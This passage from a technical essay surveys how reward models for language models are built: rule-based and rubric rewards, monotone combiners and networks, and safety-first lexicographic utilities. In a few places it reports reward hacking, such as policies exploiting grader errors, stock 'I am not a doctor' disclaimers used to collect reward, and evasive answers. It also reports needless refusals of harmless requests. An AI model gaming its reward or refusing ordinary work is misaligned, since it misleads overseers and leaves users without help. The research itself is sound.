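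The human data produced the safest model, but that model refused 15.3% of harmless requests, compared with 3.0% for the model trained with the rules. It is the better model only if one percentage point of unsafe responses is more than about 4.5 times as bad as one point of needless refusals. It was also the safest on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The team's own grader rated 99.8% of its responses free of unsafe content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with the rules and 69.3% for the one trained on helpfulness data alone. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, ranked the three models in the same order.

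Some of the human-data model's caution came from an unintended imbalance in its training data. An earlier version had refused every harmless request in the test, although safety data made up only 1% of its comparisons. Annotators had given a refusal as a bad example for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added more bad refusals before they ran the comparison above, and further corrections might have narrowed the gap. But such imbalances can go unnoticed until the end of training, whereas a rule against needless refusals penalises each one as it occurs.

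Another test came closer to deriving the safety part of the reward from stated rules alone. The researchers set the tier weights by hand, in equal steps from 1 for ideal responses to −1 for forbidden content, and multiplied them by ten. A mid-sized model trained this way was about as safe as one trained on human safety data and refused far fewer harmless requests. Using the fitted weights instead reduced needless refusals further but made the model somewhat less safe.

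### Rules that generate comparisons

An older approach uses rules to produce training data for an ordinary reward model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two responses using a written principle drawn at random from a list, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) counts 133 such principles across Anthropic's publications. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the language model to decide what harm is.

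It is possible to do without the judge by constructing responses so that the winner is known in advance. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, did this with questions from the website Stack Exchange. What they call axioms are recipes for making pairs of answers:

| Principle | Preferred answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | One with more upvotes from users | One with fewer upvotes |
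| Relevance | Any answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, written with search results | ChatGPT's answer without them |
| Truthfulness | An answer written with search results | The same answer with its facts corrupted |
| Relevant evidence | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based on irrelevant ones |
| Thoroughness | A merger of the two most upvoted answers | An answer with fewer upvotes than either |

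They trained a scorer with 220 million parameters, tiny by language-model standards, using a hinge loss. For a pair of human answers, the margin was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their upvotes, so an answer with 100 upvotes should score at least 1 higher than one with 10. Constructed pairs had a fixed margin of 0.25.

The test used 500 difficult research questions, and at least three people judged each pair of answers. The scorer agreed with the majority on 66.8% of pairs and GPT-4 on 65.4%. The difference is small, and GPT-4 rated some pairs as ties, which probably lowered its agreement. A scorer trained on upvotes alone agreed on 38.3%, well below chance. Adding the relevance pairs lowered this to 34.2%, and adding the groundedness pairs raised it to 56.5%. The upvote model had apparently learned to give low scores to the style of AI-written answers, and only pairs that contained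 such answers could correct this.

Axioms imposed through examples can also interfere with each other. Without the search results, the scorer trained on upvotes alone chose the intended answer in 70.0% of new groundedness pairs, while the scorer trained on all six principles, including groundedness, did so in only 53.4%. The six-principle scorer reached 79.0% with the search results, and a 7-billion-parameter version reached 74.3% without them, so a larger model lost less accuracy. Rosset and colleagues did not train an AI system against their scorer, so the scorer's behaviour under that pressure is unknown.

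### Rules that change with the case

All of these methods require new fitting for each new rule. A reward model can avoid this by reading the rules along with the response. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that takes a principle in plain English, a prompt and several responses. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. The same reward model could therefore be used for a customer service bot, with a principle that favours brevity, and for a research assistant, with a principle that favours detail.

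The RM-Bench test includes pairs in which a plain correct answer competes with a detailed, well-formatted wrong one. When the researchers told the model to put accuracy before style and length, it chose correctly 86.4% of the time, against 83.9% for the best competitor, which was four times as large. They also built a benchmark with 50 principles that the model had not seen in training. The model scored 81.9% on this benchmark, and GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%. A version of the model trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, so most of the benefit came from reading them.

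These numbers mainly measure agreement with other language models. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 itself, supplied the correct rankings for the benchmark, and the same four labelled all the training data. Two people checked each benchmark ranking and discarded any that either of them considered invalid, but nobody checked the training labels.

Li and colleagues kept a fixed list of 100 safety rules and chose five for each pair of responses, favouring rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two responses' scores differed most. A language model scored both responses on the five rules, and the one with the higher average was labelled as better. They retrained a version of Skywork-Reward on 1,000 pairs labelled this way, and its score on the safety part of the RewardBench test rose from 92.7% to 95.1%. Drawing five rules at random for each pair, as in Constitutional AI, gave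 93.3%, and using all 100 rules gave 93.9%. The gain came entirely from requests that a system should refuse. On harmless requests that look dangerous, the model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%.

Li and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that picking the rules on which two responses' scores differ most yields the most information about the true preference. Picking rules this way can also change which response is preferred. Suppose response A scores 0.6 higher than response B on one rule and 0.2 lower on each of four others. The average over all five rules favours B, but a system limited to one rule would pick the first and favour A. If the 0.6 is a grading error, the system has picked that rule because of the error.

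Rubric rewards use a separate list of criteria for each prompt. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer names the right diagnosis, mentions a dangerous interaction and recommends a follow-up test. Each criterion has a weight, and in some systems an answer that fails an essential criterion can't make up for it by meeting others. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that the reward developers already use for mathematics and code is a rubric with a single criterion, whether the answer matches a known solution. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers now use rubrics for tasks without such a solution and to catch faulty reasoning behind correct final answers.

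Rubrics have produced modest gains over a simple check of the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three datasets to train a model that reads images and text. Compared with that check, rubrics raised the model's average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, to about 78 in each case. Where possible, a language model only extracted a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and an ordinary program checked it. The researchers hid the correct value from the language model to keep it from copying it. Their grader was right on 95.0% of criteria. If its errors were independent, it would grade a ten-item rubric without any mistakes only about 60% of the time.

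### The labels that remain

All these methods still depend on human judgement, though less visibly than RLHF does. OpenAI added its rules to a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and its grader had learned from human demonstrations. Rosset and colleagues used votes on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. They also asked people to check each kind of pair constructed from their axioms, and dropped any kind for which people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. The language models that labelled the data for RewardAnything, and those that wrote the rubrics for Yu, Wang and colleagues, were also trained on human feedback.

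What changes is the question that people answer. A person who tunes a grader decides whether a response contains an apology, which is easier to settle than which of two responses is better. The labels also go further. A better grading prompt takes effect on every response at once, while better instructions for annotators may require throwing old comparisons away. When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the number they had labelled for their grader, the resulting model did worse than the one trained with rules. (The two sets had different annotators, so this is a rough comparison.)

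A language model that grades in place of people still needs human oversight. Mu and colleagues warn that moving safety feedback from people to a language model may magnify the model's biases, and a policy in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. People also have to keep checking how the grader interprets the rules. OpenAI found this when it tested how well its systems follow its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. Short rubrics for each test prompt made the grading more accurate, though in theory a grader needs only the Spec. People had to write or validate the rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt.

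### How detailed the rules should be

Detailed rules leave less to the grader's judgment. A detailed rule can specify that a refusal should contain a short apology and no moral criticism, whereas a general principle leaves the grader to work out what a good refusal is. In experiments with RewardAnything, principles with explicit priorities and structured rules produced more accurate rankings than vaguer ones. Published rules also let outsiders see what a developer is aiming for and object to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework that people can understand and help to shape.

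But a reward made from a list of propositions can't distinguish responses that the propositions describe identically. If no proposition covers whether a hotline serves the user's country, the rules give the same reward to a response with the US number and one with the local number, and only the ordinary reward model can separate them. Adding the proposition is easy once somebody has noticed the problem, but it is harder to cover cases nobody has foreseen, or qualities that can't easily be broken into a list. Mu and colleagues concede that their method suits safety better than essay writing, and suggest leaving qualities such as an essay's coherence to human comparisons. The result with all 100 safety rules also shows that adding rules doesn't always help.

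OpenAI has since moved some way towards general values. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five of them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision removed much of the detailed style guidance, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, but added new defaults, for example on following social norms.

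This retreat from rules was limited. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most rules survive as defaults that users and developers can change, alongside a few firm limits, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He observes that the absolute prohibitions are unchanged and that the document still consists of rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character. He also disputes that the deletions were stylistic, because they included sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious.

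A public document can also become more general while the reward used in training stays detailed. OpenAI's graders did better with a rubric than with the Spec alone, which suggests that the reward will keep some detail. If a developer deletes a rule from the reward, the grader has to judge the cases that rule covered by its own standards, which it learned largely from human-written text and human feedback. This is an improvement only if the grader judges those cases better without the rule, and people have to label some of them to find out.

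## Building monotonicity into a reward model

When Mu and colleagues fitted weights to their safety features, the loss discouraged positive weights on bad traits but didn't rule them out. A monotonicity requirement rules them out, provided that developers score bad traits in reverse so that a higher number is always better. Developers can build the requirement into the form of the function or check it after training.

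### Scores in, reward out

In the usual design, a separate function, here called the combiner, computes the reward from a response's attribute scores. It can be small because its input is a short list of numbers rather than text.

The default combiner is a weighted sum, which is monotone as long as no weight is negative. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists several sources for the weights, including the people who write the rubric and preference data. It also points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a grader's politeness score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when a response becomes polite, but its accuracy score rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the response becomes accurate. With equal weights, politeness counts four times as much as accuracy.

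Weighted sums also can't represent many reasonable preferences. Suppose an evaluator wants safety to reach level 2 and cares more about helpfulness after that. The evaluator prefers helpfulness 1 and safety 2 to helpfulness 2 and safety 1, but also prefers helpfulness 3 and safety 2 to helpfulness 2 and safety 3. A weighted sum that gets the first comparison right must give safety the larger weight, so it gets the second one wrong. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that for some monotone preferences, even the best model that transforms each score separately and multiplies scores together has an error of the same order as guessing.

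One method assumes only monotonicity. It fits a monotone table with a value for each combination of scores, penalizes departures from a weighted sum, and uses held-out data to set the strength of the penalty. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, it cut reducible error (the part a better model could remove) by as much as 69% compared with linear regression, though the gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. A table is practical only for a few coarse scores because the number of combinations grows quickly. Three criteria rated from 1 to 4 have 64 combinations, but ten have over a million.

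In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of ten language-model judges to predict ratings by simulated users. A plain average explained 49.8% of the variance, linear regression 54.4%, a sum of fitted curves (one per judge) 57.5% and a small neural network 57.8%. Neither of the last two was guaranteed to be monotone. Harmlessness was among the scores that contributed least to the sum of curves, and a monotonicity guarantee wouldn't have prevented that, because a reward that doesn't depend on harmlessness at all still never falls when harmlessness rises. A developer who wants safety to affect the reward also needs a minimum slope, which can be set by adding, for instance, 0.1 times the safety score to a monotone reward.

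Some combiners in current use are monotone but are not sums. Yu and colleagues' rubric system for images and text computes a weighted sum, then sets it to zero if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them. This is monotone if the weights are non-negative, because raising a score never lowers the sum or causes it to be set to zero. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tried giving all the criteria to a language model that returns a single number. This avoids tuning the weights, but meeting one more criterion could then lower the reward.

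Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate, and their accuracy can get worse during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two judges on criteria written by physicians. One judge is from the same model family as the grader used in training. Before training, that judge passed the response and the other failed it on 27.5% of the criteria. After training against rubrics, the share rose to between 44% and 46% in three runs. A monotone combiner would have rewarded the policy for each of those passes that the grader also gave.

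A combiner can also take inputs in which it need not be monotone. For example, it can use the topic of the prompt to give safety more weight in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The monotonicity guarantee applies only when two responses have the same values for these inputs. Information about the prompt meets this condition, since all responses to a prompt share it. But if an input is a numerical summary of the whole response, two different responses will almost never have the same value, so the guarantee will apply to almost no real pair.

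### Non-negative weights and what they cost

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed curve called an activation function. If all weights are non-negative and the activation function never decreases as its input increases, raising an input to the network can't lower any unit's output, and so can't lower the reward. The constants can be positive or negative. To keep the weights non-negative, developers typically train an unrestricted number and use its square or absolute value as the weight, according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025).

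The trouble comes from ReLU, the most popular activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph bends only upwards, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one, so the whole network is convex.

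Suppose quality can be 0, 1 or 2, and a developer wants rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, because turning a bad answer into an acceptable one matters more than polishing it further. If a convex function *f* has the right values at both ends, then

$$f(1) \le \frac{f(0)+f(2)}{2} = 0.5$$

No non-negative ReLU network can produce the three rewards, however large it is. The outputs with the smallest maximum error are 0.15, 0.65 and 1.15, each 0.15 away from its target. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the square root as another example. Any non-negative ReLU network differs from it by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1.

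With two attributes, convexity rules out a preference for balance. Suppose a response with helpfulness 2 and safety 0 deserves a reward of 0, as does one with helpfulness 0 and safety 2, while a response with 1 on both deserves 1. Monotonicity allows this, because none of the three is at least as good as another on both scores. But the balanced response lies halfway between the other two, so a convex reward that gives them 0 can give it at most 0. This is awkward for a safety reward, because it favours responses that do extremely well on one score and badly on another.

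### Minima, maxima and lattices

Joseph Sill's min-max network, from the late 1990s, avoids the problem. It sorts linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, takes the largest value in each group and returns the smallest of these maxima:

$$R(x) = \min_{j}\,\max_{k}\,\big(w_{jk}\cdot x + b_{jk}\big), \qquad w_{jk} \ge 0$$

Maxima bend the function upwards and minima bend it downwards, and neither can make a rising function fall. Two groups with one linear function each are enough for the quality example:

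$$R(x) = \min(0.8x,\; 0.6 + 0.2x)$$

At quality 0, 1 and 2, this gives rewards of exactly 0, 0.8 and 1. The minimum of helpfulness and safety likewise gives the three rewards in the balance example.

Sill proved that min-max networks can approximate every continuous monotone function on a bounded range. But they are hard to train, because a single linear function determines the reward of any given response, and training on that response doesn't update the others. Liu, Han and colleagues report in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that min-max networks don't work well in practice.

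A recent variant feeds each maximum into a small non-negative network before taking the minimum. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove that this variant can approximate any continuous monotone function whose slopes are bounded. They built it to certify that physical systems, including a simulated road network with 1,000 variables, stay out of unsafe states. They did not test it on rewards, but the number of inputs is unlikely to be an obstacle for a reward combiner.

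A lattice is a look-up table with interpolation. If helpfulness and safety are each scored between 0 and 1, the developer stores a reward for each corner of the square, say 0 when both are 0, 0.3 for helpfulness alone, 0.4 for safety alone and 1 for both. A response with 0.5 on each gets the average of the corners, 0.425. The function is monotone if the stored reward never falls along an edge of the square as helpfulness or safety rises, which takes four comparisons to check. But the number of corners doubles with each attribute, reaching 1,024 for ten attributes and over a million for twenty. Deep lattice networks therefore combine many small lattices that each use a few inputs, though they still tend to be large. On one dataset of blog posts, Liu and colleagues needed 8,492 parameters for their own network and 27,903 for the deep lattice network, which was slightly less accurate.

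### Constrained networks that can represent any monotone function

ReLU is flat on the left and rises on the right. Its mirror image, −ReLU(−z), rises on the left and is flat on the right, so it bends downwards. Sartor and colleagues prove that a four-layer network with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if its layers alternate between the two. The same holds for a four-layer network that uses only ordinary ReLU but has no positive weights, which is surprising at first. Two sign reversals cancel, so the output still rises with the input, and the reversals turn every other ReLU into its mirror image. Even two layers are enough for the quality example:

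$$R(x) = 1 - 0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) - 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x)$$

At quality 0, the two ReLU terms are 1 and 2, so the reward is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0. At quality 1, they are 0 and 1, so the reward is 0.8. At quality 2, both are 0, so the reward is 1.

Sartor and colleagues then remove the restriction on the weights altogether. They split each layer's weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻ and compute

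$$W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b$$

where σ is the activation. The first term rises with x because its weights are positive. In the second, σ(−x) falls as x rises, and the negative weights turn that fall into a rise. Training can move every weight freely across zero and the layer stays monotone, which also makes training less sensitive to the starting values.

The following results from Sartor and colleagues are test accuracies on three standard prediction tasks: whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend (the COMPAS dataset), whether borrowers would default, and whether patients had heart disease.

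| Monotone method | Reoffending | Loan default | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% |
| Ordinary network with a certificate | 68.8% | 65.2% | not tested |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid activation | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% |
| Layers with split weights | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% |

The sigmoid activation curves upward and then downward, so the network in the fourth row isn't limited to convex functions. When Liu and colleagues gave non-negative weights to a network with the same structure as their own ReLU network, it reached only 67.3% on the reoffending data. The two teams may have tuned their networks differently, but the gap suggests that convexity reduced accuracy more than monotonicity did. None of these datasets involves rewards for AI systems, and each requires monotonicity in only two to five of its features,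 so the figures are a rough guide at best.

### How large a monotone network has to be

Mikulincer and Reichman study networks with non-negative weights whose units switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Four layers are enough to match any monotone dataset exactly, with *dn* + 2*n* units for *n* examples and *d* attributes. A thousand responses with five scores each would take 7,000 units. To approximate a whole function within ε, if its slope is at most L and every score lies between 0 and 1, a sufficient number of units is

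$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 800 units for two attributes and about 39 million for five. These are upper bounds, and smooth functions will often need far fewer.

There is also a lower bound on network size when weights must be non-negative. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function that an unrestricted network can approximate closely with a number of units polynomial in *d*, while a network with non-negative weights needs exponentially many just to get within 1/2. The proof relies on a classic result that some monotone functions require far larger logical circuits if NOT gates aren't allowed. Negative weights are the counterpart of NOT gates, and can reduce the number of units needed even when the function is monotone.

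This probably matters little for a combiner with ten scores. The hard function encodes a graph problem, and nobody has shown that human preferences resemble it. The result matters more for a developer who wants monotonicity in hundreds of inputs. It is also a reason to consider networks that have some negative weights but are monotone overall.

### Certifying an ordinary network

One such network solves the quality example:

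$$R(x) = 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The two-unit model's slope is 0.8 up to quality 1 and 0.2 after that, so the reward always rises with quality despite the negative weight of −0.6. Changing that weight to −0.9 would make the second slope −0.1, and above quality 1, better responses would get lower rewards. This is easy to check with two units, but 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own slope.

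Liu and colleagues hand this search to a solver. In a two-layer ReLU network with output weights a_i, the slope in attribute ℓ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i z_i\, a_i\, w_{i\ell}$$

where z_i is 1 if unit *i* is active and 0 if not. Linear constraints tie each z_i to the input x, so finding the lowest slope anywhere in the input range is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the lowest slope is at least 0, the network is monotone over the entire range. The solver doesn't even have to find the exact minimum, since any proof that it is not negative will do.

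Testing one feature at a time can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues show a network that looked monotone around one person's record when they varied each of the four relevant features alone, but they found a violation when they changed several together.

To obtain a network that passes, they add a soft penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{\ell}\max\big(0,\,-\partial f/\partial x_\ell\big)^2\Big]$$

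The penalty is positive wherever the slope is negative. They estimated it from 1,024 random inputs at each training step and ran the solver after training. If the network failed, they multiplied λ by ten and trained again. With this formula the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero, so they had to add a small margin.

In one certified network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone input to the output had a negative product of weights, so inspecting signs could not have established that the network was monotone. Checking 100 units took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core machine, but an exact solution becomes impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues certify two layers at a time, which rejects some networks that are monotone as a whole. The method is adequate for a combiner, but not for a language model that reads the response itself.

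Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, correct the network's output instead of its weights. For each input, a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning another input that is no better on any monotone feature, identical on the rest, and yet gets a higher output. The corrected output is the highest one it finds:

$$f^{u}(x) = \max\{\,f(x') : x' \le x \text{ on the monotone features},\; x' = x \text{ on the others}\,\}$$

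If safety levels 1 to 4 have rewards of 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, the corrected rewards are 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Each corrected reward is the maximum of the original rewards at that level and below. The result is always monotone because raising the level only adds candidates to that maximum. It can still be flat, as it is here between levels 2 and 3, where the policy gains nothing by improving safety.

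Ordinary networks often need such a correction. Sivaraman and colleagues found counterexamples to monotonicity for up to half of the data points in a dataset on cars' fuel economy, and for up to 98% in another setting. Removing the violations barely reduced accuracy, which stayed at 85% on heart disease data and 84% on income data. On the fuel economy data, the mean squared error went from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on the features involved, a change well within the variation between runs.

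The correction calls a solver for every prediction, which added as much as a few seconds each time in their tests. At two seconds each, scoring a million responses during policy training would take 23 days. Certification requires one successful check after the reward model is finished, and the constructions need no solver. For a new combiner with a few scores, a construction such as the split-weight layers is probably the best choice. Certification better suits a developer who already has a small trained network and wants to keep it.

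### Diminishing returns

The quality example was monotonic, and it also made the step from 0 to 1 worth more than the step from 1 to 2. Economists often make the same assumption about consumption. Under the Inada conditions, more of a good is always better, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. The conditions also require the benefit of another unit to approach zero as the amount grows, and to increase without limit as the amount approaches zero.

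Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply this idea to separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. With the settings they chose, they transform a reward *r* before adding it to the other:

$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r+1) & \text{if } r > 0\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

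Here 0 is the threshold for an acceptable response. Raising harmlessness from −1 to 0 adds 2 to the total, raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.22. (The slope below the threshold is 2 and not infinite, so the function is only inspired by the conditions.)

The transformation changes only the harmlessness score. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.5 for both. Both total 1 before the transformation, but afterward A totals −1 and B about 0.9. Enough helpfulness can still offset any amount of harm, but it takes twice as much as before.

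They trained one 2-billion-parameter language model on the transformed reward and another on the plain sum, and a larger model compared their answers. Excluding ties, it judged the answers from the model trained on the transformed reward more harmless 75% of the time and more helpful 52% of the time. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The model trained on the plain sum had learned to get reward by using stock phrases, such as saying it was not a doctor when asked how to check a surge protector.

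The results give little support for the logarithm. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues kept the double penalty below the threshold but used a straight line above it, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness, about as good overall as with the logarithm. When they kept the logarithm and removed the double penalty, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model evaded questions. Most of the benefit seems to come from the change of slope at the threshold, which is a form of diminishing returns that a non-negative ReLU network can't represent. The evidence is limited to one small model and an automated judge.

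### Does a vote for a response help it?

Monotonicity can also describe how rewards change with new feedback. If somebody adds a comparison in which A beats B and the developer refits the reward model, A's reward may fall, even though one would expect it to rise.

Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give an example with a reward that is a weighted sum of two features. A has features (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1). With weights of 1 and 0.9, A gets a reward of 1, B gets 2 and C gets 0.9. A new vote can move A closer to B only by lowering the first weight. If it lowers that weight to 0.8, A drops to 0.8 and B to 1.6. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but A has lost reward and fallen behind C, which was not part of the vote.

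A's gain on B is no accident. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove that adding a comparison widens the gap in favour of the winner, for a broad class of methods that includes reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry model. If the new comparison has a very small weight ε, the gap between A and B changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,(1-p)\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

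Here p is the probability the model already gave to A winning, g lists how much the gap changes with each parameter, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. At a strict minimum the loss curves upwards in every direction, so the last factor is positive whenever g is not zero.

This guarantee is local and assumes that training has reached a strict minimum, but large networks usually have many directions in which the loss is flat, and developers often stop training early. It also covers only a comparison with a tiny weight, although Bareilles and colleagues argue that one vote among very many is close to this case. For a linear reward on fixed features with suitable regularisation, they prove that adding any number of votes for A over B never shrinks the gap between them.

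Even then, the guarantee covers only the gap between the two responses that were compared. A's own reward is also guaranteed to rise if changing the data about any response affects that response at least as much as any other. Bareilles and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a language model meets this condition across all possible responses to a prompt. They also trained six Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. A training step sometimes lowered the score of the preferred response and sometimes raised that of the rejected one. If the probabilities of both responses fall, the policy shifts towards responses that nobody compared.

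In a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for each response, a vote never hurts the response it favours, but the model can't predict scores for responses outside the data. Fageot and colleagues identify a class of features that keeps this guarantee while allowing some generalisation. Non-overlapping categories are one example. A video's score could be the sum of a score for its channel and a correction for that video, so that votes on one video also affect the scores of others on the same channel. In simulations, models of this class were more accurate than separate scores, especially with little data. The features that a language model computes from text don't necessarily belong to this class.

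A reward can be monotone in the attributes without being monotone in the feedback. In the example with A, B and C, a vote for A lowers A's reward, even though both weights stay positive and the reward stays monotone in both features. A can never come out ahead under a monotone reward, and neither can the chemistry lesson that a classifier had scored as less safe than poison instructions. Further votes for A can only push the first weight towards zero, and at zero the reward ignores that feature for every response. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum slope, but if the labellers were right about A, the minimum slope preserves the error. Labellers who understand how the model responds also have a reason to misreport their preferences, since an honest vote for A may lower its reward.

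## Making one objective take priority over another

Under a monotone reward, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a loss of safety. Lexicographic priority rules out the exchange: safety decides every comparison, and helpfulness counts only when two options are equally safe. (The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.)

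If the scores are coarse enough, a single number can rank finished responses so that one objective always takes priority over another, but it can't rank policies this way because they produce good and bad responses with various probabilities.

### Preferences without continuity

Strict priority for safety breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because it allows no break-even gambles between safe and unsafe outcomes. In 1954 Hausner worked out what remains without continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some list of utilities u = (u₁, …, u_d) represents them:

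$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge_{\text{lex}} u(B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

The symbol ≥_lex means comparing the first entries and moving to the next only if they tie. A lottery's list is still the average of its outcomes' lists. If d = 1, this is the ordinary theorem.

The ordinary utility was unique up to scale and shift, but the list can be changed in more ways without affecting the preferences. If safety comes first and helpfulness second, we can rescale each entry and also add any multiple of the safety entry to the helpfulness entry. The preferences stay the same because the helpfulness entry matters only when two options have equal safety entries. The preferences therefore don't determine an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness.

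### An outcome that no odds can offset

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the list has and what they stand for. Shakerinava and colleagues settle both with an axiom called Safety First. It assumes an unsafe outcome o† such that, for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and every ε > 0,

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

Any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one.

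No utility with a single entry satisfies this. Suppose one did, and take two safe lotteries with u(p) > u(q). Mixing p with the unsafe outcome gives εu(o†) + (1 − ε)u(p), which exceeds u(q) whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{u(p)-u(q)}{u(p)-u(o^{\dagger})}$$

The right-hand side is positive, so a small enough risk always violates the axiom. In the earlier dosing example, the correct dose had utility 1 and a referral to the pharmacist had utility 0.9. If a fatal dose has utility −1,000, answering beats referring once the risk of a fatal dose is below about 1 in 10,000. A utility of −1,000,000 only lowers that threshold to about 1 in 10 million.

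Replacing the average with another formula doesn't help. Each level of risk would need its own interval of numbers to rank lotteries with that risk by helpfulness, and the intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of risk between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

Two numbers per outcome are enough to give safety priority. Each safe outcome o gets (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes, and every unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is then minus the probability of an unsafe outcome. Because all unsafe outcomes get the same pair, this utility can't rank one as worse than another.

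For an agent that acts in many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness. If e is a safe event that doesn't end the sequence, and the plan τ that follows it has probability q of ending in disaster, then

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(-q,\;\; (1-q)\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

A reward of 10 now counts as 9 if the rest of the plan carries a 10% risk of an unsafe event. The unsafe event ends the sequence, so nothing afterwards affects the utility. An agent with these preferences would have no reason to limit the damage after a disaster.

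Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that with such lists, as with ordinary rewards, a finite environment has a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state. With a constraint on expected cost, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. The proof assumes a discount below 1 at every priority level, but the formula above doesn't discount the risk of disaster, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that formula. Adding a small discount would fix this, but it would treat distant disasters as less serious than near ones.

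### A reward derived from three properties

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, looked for a single number that puts safety first. Their method trains a language model to reason about the risks of a request before it answers. The reward R depends on a helpfulness score H and a safety score S, both between −1 and 1, with S positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. They set three requirements:

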